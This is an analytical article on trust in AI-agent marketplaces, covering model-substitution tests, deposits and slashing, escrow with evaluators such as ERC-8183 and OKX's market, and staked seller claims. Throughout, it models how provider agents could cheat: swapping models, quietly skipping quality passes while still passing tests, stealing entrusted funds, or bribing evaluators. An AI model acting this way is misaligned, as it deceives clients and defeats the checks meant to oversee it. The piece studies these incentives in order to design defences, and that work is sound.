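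The buyer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, or a provider could show a statement from one machine and answer requests from another. If the attested software doesn't fix the system prompt, the provider could still add hidden instructions.

Cryptographic proofs work without special chips. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights, but creating one takes far too long. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. The methods have improved since, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still considered the overhead substantial for large language models.

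### Using the results in scores and routing

As with malware scans, most of the providers flagged by a first test may be honest, so a failed test should lead to a second one. Suppose ten of 1,000 providers substitute another model on 10% of requests, and the market sends each provider 130 probes as above. About ten cheats and 42 honest providers would fail. If they all took the test again, about nine cheats and two honest providers would fail a second time.

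The router can reduce a provider's traffic after the first failure and stop sending requests for that model after the second. It should keep the provider's other models available unless they fail too, since a bad template may affect only one model. *Token Arena* (2026), which scores how closely endpoints follow the original model, doesn't penalise compression that the provider discloses in the product's name. A market can likewise list an 8-bit version as a separate product with its own price and ratings.

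When a model changes, its old ratings should stay with the old version. If the operator can't tell when the change happened, it can exclude ratings left after the last test the model passed. More frequent tests shorten that period. At two probes a day, a provider that starts swapping 10% of its requests would go undetected for ten days on average, and one that starts swapping all of them would go undetected for about a day. These averages again assume no false alarms.

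An operator routing requests doesn't always need to know why a provider does worse, because a bad setting harms the customer as much as a secret substitute does. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measures each provider's accuracy, cost, speed and availability on different kinds of tasks without trying to explain the differences. The cause matters more when the marketplace is deciding on a penalty.

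None of these tests shows whether an agent does good work, so somebody still has to check the translation. The translator could run the model it listed and still reverse clause 14, because the model can make that mistake. It could also stop doing its second pass over the text without changing the test result. Another translator might switch to a better model and fail the test even though its work improved.

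## Deposits, escrow and the point at which cheating pays

A translator that passes every model test can still skip its second pass over the text to save $5 a job. A good reputation doesn't always keep a provider from cheating, so markets add safeguards that make it riskier. They can take a deposit from the provider and confiscate it after proven misconduct (slashing), or hold the buyer's payment in escrow.

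### How a good reputation becomes a temptation

An agent that converts currency for other agents might keep a 5% fee from the money clients send it and return the rest. The better its reputation, the more money it holds at any moment, and the more it could steal.

Gatta and colleagues model a provider's reputation as a score *F* and a depth *M*, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both are between 0 and 1, and together they determine *v*, the value that clients entrust to the provider in each period. The paper's numerical work uses *v* = √(*FM*), so a provider with a perfect score but a depth of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the business that a fully established provider gets.

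In each period the provider either works honestly or steals what it can and starts again. The gains for that period are:

- from cheating, (*s* − *k*)*v* − *r*
- from honesty, *fv* − *akv* − *c*

Here *s* is the share of the money that it can steal, *k* is its deposit as a share of *v*, *r* is the cost of starting again, and *f* is its fee. Keeping a dollar of deposit locked up for one period costs *a*, and doing good work costs *c*.

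In the simplest case, there is no deposit, good work costs almost nothing and the record barely changes from one period to the next. The currency agent can steal half of what it handles. Starting again costs $20, and a new identity attracts $10 of business per period. The owner discounts the future so heavily that all future fees are worth only five periods' fees, or 25% of *v*.

| Value handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
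|---|---|---|
| $50 | $12.50 | $7 |
| $72 | $18 | $18 |
| $500 | $125 | $232 |

The agent is honest until it handles more than $72, and then it steals. As its reputation grows, it can steal more and would lose more by stealing, but the amount it can steal grows faster.

With a 5% fee, stealing half the money brings in as much as ten periods of honest work. An owner who values future business at 20 periods' fees therefore never gains by stealing in this example, and the owner's reputation becomes more worth protecting as it grows. The operator can't tell an owner who plans to stay for years from one who plans to close the business next month, because both have the same record.

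### How large the deposit has to be

Setting the two one-period gains equal and leaving out *c* gives the deposit at which stealing stops paying:

*k* = (*s* − *f* − *r*/*v*) / (1 − *a*)

The formula uses the highest value of *v*, where the temptation to cheat is greatest. If the agent can steal half the money, charges 5%, restarts for free and pays 2% for locked capital, *k* is 0.45 / 0.98, or about 46%. An agent handling $1,000 at a time would have to deposit $459. A higher fee or a more expensive restart would reduce the required deposit.

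The formula leaves out the cost of good work, so a deposit of this size can stop theft but still let the agent do the job badly and keep both its deposit and its fee.

It also leaves out future earnings, which an established provider loses by cheating. Suppose a new identity attracts a share *w* of the old one's business, and the owner values each dollar next period at β dollars today. With free restarts, a cheat would go on cheating under every new name, so the paper's formulas for a slowly changing record give

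*k* = [*s*(1 − β + β*w*) − *f*] / (1 − β + β*w* − *a*).

The table applies this to the most established agent. Its first column converts β into 1 / (1 − β), the value of all future fees as a number of periods' fees.

| Value of the future, in periods' fees | Deposit if a new identity gets 1% of the old business | Deposit if it gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% |
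| 20 | None | 18% |

Future earnings can replace most of the deposit, but only if the owner is patient and a new identity attracts little business. A newcomer with no record to lose would still need to deposit the full 46%, though that is only $4.60 on a $10 job. An operator can't observe an owner's patience, so the one-period figure is safer, and Gatta and colleagues suggest it as one way to set the requirement.

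In numerical solutions of the full model, with a 6% fee and 70% of the money open to theft, larger deposits and more patient owners generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating paid. The simple formulas were accurate when new results had a weight of 0.1% in the record, but became less accurate as that weight rose to 20%.

The temptation to cheat also depends on what the market does to an agent it catches. Suppose the agent has a score of 0.9 and each new result has a weight of 10%. If it steals, gets a zero and carries on under the same name, its score falls to 0.81. It still has a long record, so it keeps about 95% of its business. A new identity in the numerical model starts with about 1% of the maximum business. In the full solution, cheating generally paid in fewer situations when cheats had to start again. An operator should therefore delist an identity after proven theft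 instead of just averaging the bad rating into a long record, though cheap new identities weaken this penalty too.

These results are theoretical, and the model assumes that a cheat always loses its deposit. If the market could prove only half of all thefts, the deposit would have to rise from 46% to 94% of the value handled. If it could prove only one in ten, the deposit would have to be more than five times that value.

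Cheating is easier to prove in blockchain networks, where slashing began. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) describe slashing as an automated penalty that these networks added because rewards alone did not secure good-faith work, and they find that the penalties vary considerably. The networks can punish offences such as signing two conflicting records, which software can verify from the signatures, whereas someone has to read clause 14 to see that it is wrong.

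### Escrow with an evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose an Ethereum standard that gives this task to an evaluator. The standard is still a draft. A $9 translation would go through these steps:

1. The purchasing agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of one evaluator. It can name the translator immediately or choose one later, for example after collecting bids.
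2. The two sides agree on the price, and the purchasing agent pays $9 into the contract.
3. The translator submits a reference to the finished work, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the contract pays the translator minus any fees. Or the evaluator rejects it, and the contract returns the full $9 to the buyer.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

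Once the buyer has paid in, it can't withdraw the money on its own before the deadline, which protects the translator. But the standard lets buyers name themselves as evaluators, so a buyer can read a good translation, reject it and get the $9 back, and the translator can't appeal. The translator can also go unpaid if the evaluator goes offline, because the buyer gets a refund when the evaluator doesn't respond.

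ADRP, a dispute-resolution proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF (2026), treats silence as approval instead. This protects providers when a judge doesn't respond, but buyers who notice a mistake too late bear the loss.

#### Who pays the evaluator

In the reference code for ERC-8183, the evaluator gets a percentage of the price only if it accepts the work. This fee comes out of the translator's earnings. At 5%, the evaluator would earn 45 cents for approving our translation and nothing for rejecting it, while having the contract translated again to check it would cost $9. The evaluator would therefore make the most money by approving everything unread. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove that bias, but the fee still wouldn't cover a proper check.

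The evaluator can also take a bribe. A careless translator that has spent $2 on the job gets $9 if the evaluator approves the work and nothing otherwise. The translator could offer the evaluator $3, more than six times the official fee, and still make a profit. The translator's owner could also run an evaluation service under another name and wait for buyers to choose it. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs.

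A 5% evaluator's fee on a one-cent currency lookup would be a twentieth of a cent, but having a language model read 5,000 tokens at $5 per million costs 2.5 cents, more than the purchase. One developer in the forum thread *ERC-8183* reports replacing the percentage with a fixed fee for small jobs on a test network. That may cover the evaluator's costs, but it can't make a separate check on a one-cent purchase worthwhile.

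Grouping small purchases can make checking them affordable. A buyer could put 1,000 lookups into one $10 job and have the evaluator check 20 of them at random for 50 cents. If a tenth of the lookups were wrong, the sample would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

Another contributor to the thread asked why a satisfied buyer can't release the money itself, which would be faster and more private. A market could allow this and call in an evaluator only when the buyer objects. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with deposits. The provider posts a stake with its result, and anyone who disputes the result within a set period has to post a bond. One or more verifiers then decide. If nobody objects, the result becomes final and the provider gets its stake back. This saves money on undisputed jobs, but a buyer who could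 lose only $9 on a translation may not risk a large bond to challenge it.

#### Deposits from evaluators

Developers in the ERC-8183 discussion suggest that evaluators post deposits too. A minimum stake and a waiting period would make it expensive to set up throwaway evaluators, and bad evaluators would lose their stakes. The contract would assign evaluators pseudo-randomly, with chances proportional to their stakes, so that a client couldn't pick a friendly one. As one of the developers notes, this works only if an evaluator loses more than it gains from corruption. A $100 deposit might be enough to protect a $9 translation, but it wouldn't deter an evaluator who is offered a $5,000 bribe.

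Random assignment also favours wealthier participants, as it does in Bittensor. A principal with 20% of the stake would judge about 20% of the jobs. If five evaluators chosen this way voted on each job, that principal would control a majority only about 6% of the time, but the market would have to pay five evaluators.

It is harder to establish that an evaluator was wrong. If the market slashes evaluators who vote against the majority, each has a reason to vote as it expects the others to. An evaluator that reads clause 14 carefully could lose its deposit because four others approved a fluent translation. Commit-reveal, which Bittensor uses to prevent copying, doesn't prevent such guessing. CryptoSlate lists attested hardware and cryptographic proofs as possible ways to back up evaluators' judgments, but notes that none is a settled standard. Even these would prove only which program ran,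 not whether its judgment was correct.

### Escrow and disputes in OKX's marketplace

OKX, a cryptocurrency company, launched a beta marketplace for agents on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list agents there and agents post work. Complex jobs use escrow, while standardised services take instant payment for each call.

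OKX's (2026) instructions for agents using its task market describe three roles. A user agent posts a task and reviews the result, a service provider does the work, and evaluator agents vote on disputes by commit-reveal. All three use ERC-8004 identities, and the agents can negotiate and deliver work without a person approving each step. OKX's procedure brings in evaluators only if there is a dispute, unlike ERC-8183's basic procedure, so most jobs should need no outside check.

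The description of the evaluator's role mentions votes but no deposit, so buyers can't assume that these evaluators have money at risk. It is also unclear how much of the system worked at launch. *OKX's Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, the announcement of its payment protocol, lists escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". A news report from around the launch, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, still described both that way. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* says that another company, GenLayer, is contributing dispute-resolution infrastructure.

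OKX also says it is helping to develop ERC-8183 and that its payment protocol will implement the standard. Its planned additions include partial claims, which would let a provider collect some of the money during a long job. This would reduce what the provider loses if the evaluator rejects the final result, but increase what the buyer loses if the provider disappears halfway through.

These documents describe a reasonable design but give no evidence of how well it works in disputes. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how many jobs went to a vote, how often evaluators disagreed, and how often an independent expert would have reached the same decision.

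### Deposits behind sellers' claims

A seller can also attach a deposit to a particular promise. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested such staked claims as a defence against fraudulent advertising, using 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. They report that staked claims limited deception and promoted honesty. Experimental evidence for deposits is rare, but people in an experiment may behave differently from software agents that can create new accounts and test thousands of strategies.

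A staked claim could separate good legal translators from bad ones. Suppose a translator promises that its translation of a contract contains no errors of meaning, and forfeits $75 if a buyer proves otherwise. Buyers pay $9 for a translation with this promise and $6 for one without it. As before, buyers notice one wrong translation in ten.

| Translator | Chance of losing the $75 | Profit per job with the promise | Profit per job without it |
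|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 95% right | 0.5% | $0.63 | −$2.00 |
| Careless, 60% right | 4% | $4.00 | $4.00 |

At $75, the careless translator gains nothing by making the promise, and at any higher amount it would lose money. The careful one can still earn a profit, so the promise gives buyers evidence that the translator is careful, which a listing alone could not.

But the careful translator could make the promise and then skip its second pass, which would cut its accuracy to 80% and its costs to $3, and raise its profit to $4.50 a job. The deposit shows that a translator can do good work but doesn't make it do so. Preventing this would take a deposit of about $333. As with an entry fee of that size, honest mistakes would then cost the careful translator $1.67 a job, more than it earns.

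A market also has to limit which claims sellers can stake money on. "No errors of meaning" is hard to judge, and nobody can disprove "the best legal translator". A claim such as "every numbered clause in the original appears in the translation" covers less, but software can check it easily.

### What deposits cost honest providers

#### Wrongful confiscation

An operator can act on the rate of errors instead of the first error, as with complaints. Suppose it picks 20 of a translator's next 200 jobs at random, checks them fully, and takes the deposit if four or more are wrong. A translator that is right 95% of the time has a 1.6% chance of losing its deposit, compared with 59% for one that always skips the second pass.

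Skipping the second pass on all 200 jobs saves $1,000, so a deposit of about $1,750 would make doing so unprofitable. The careful translator would lose an average of 14 cents a job through bad luck, instead of $1.67, and the checks would add 90 cents a job, bringing its costs to about $9.04 a job. Buyers value its translations at $9.50 each, so this market could stay open. However, a translator that skipped the second pass only occasionally would still gain, and preventing that would require a larger deposit.

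The operator also has to decide who gets the confiscated money. If it all goes to the buyer, a buyer could gain $1,750 from a false complaint about a $9 translation. If it goes to the evaluator, the evaluator profits from finding fault. The operator could instead refund the buyer, cover any proven loss up to a limit, and put the rest into a fund for future checks. ADRP discourages false complaints with a filing fee, which the complainant gets back only by winning. It rejects tokenised stakes and has the parties name a pool of arbiters in advance.

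#### Poor newcomers and locked money

A deposit of $1,750 is about 15 times what the average provider in Ramji and colleagues' payment data received in five months. The provider eventually gets the deposit back, unlike an entry fee, but must have the money up front.

Scaling the deposit to the value of the work makes entry easier. At 46%, a new currency agent could deposit $4.60 to take on one $10 transaction, then add to the deposit as it grew. The operator would have to count all transactions in progress, because an agent that used the same $4.60 to back fifty transactions at once could steal from all of them. AgentValve's reservations prevent a similar problem with trust capacity.

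Locked money also has a running cost, which the provider pays only while it stays honest. If this cost were 10% per period, a 50% deposit would use up the currency agent's entire 5% fee. Gatta and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and leave open whether deposits that large would defeat their purpose. Under their assumptions, a larger deposit can make cheating relatively more attractive to some highly reputed agents, but when records change slowly, the effect is never large enough to make an honest agent cheat.

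In the paper's model, larger deposits also reduce the effort of providers that stay honest. The deposit costs more as the business grows, so a provider profits less from attracting more business and has less reason to improve its work. Paying interest on deposits would help. The paper also suggests accepting assets with few other uses, but a token like that can lose value quickly, and the penalty for cheating would fall by the same proportion.

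#### Harm larger than the deposit

The formulas assume that a provider can steal at most the value it handles, but many agents can do more damage than that. A $9 translation that reverses a liability cap could cost the manufacturer millions, and an email add-on that handles no money can leak every password in a mailbox.

A provider can also gain more by cheating than it was entrusted with. Suppose an auditor puts up a $50,000 deposit and earns $5,000 for examining a program that controls $10 million. If the auditor finds a security hole, it can omit the hole from its report and exploit it to empty the program. Losing the deposit would hardly matter. A deposit large enough to prevent this would exclude almost every auditor. The customer therefore needs to know the auditor's legal identity, and should limit how much money the program can pay out in a day.
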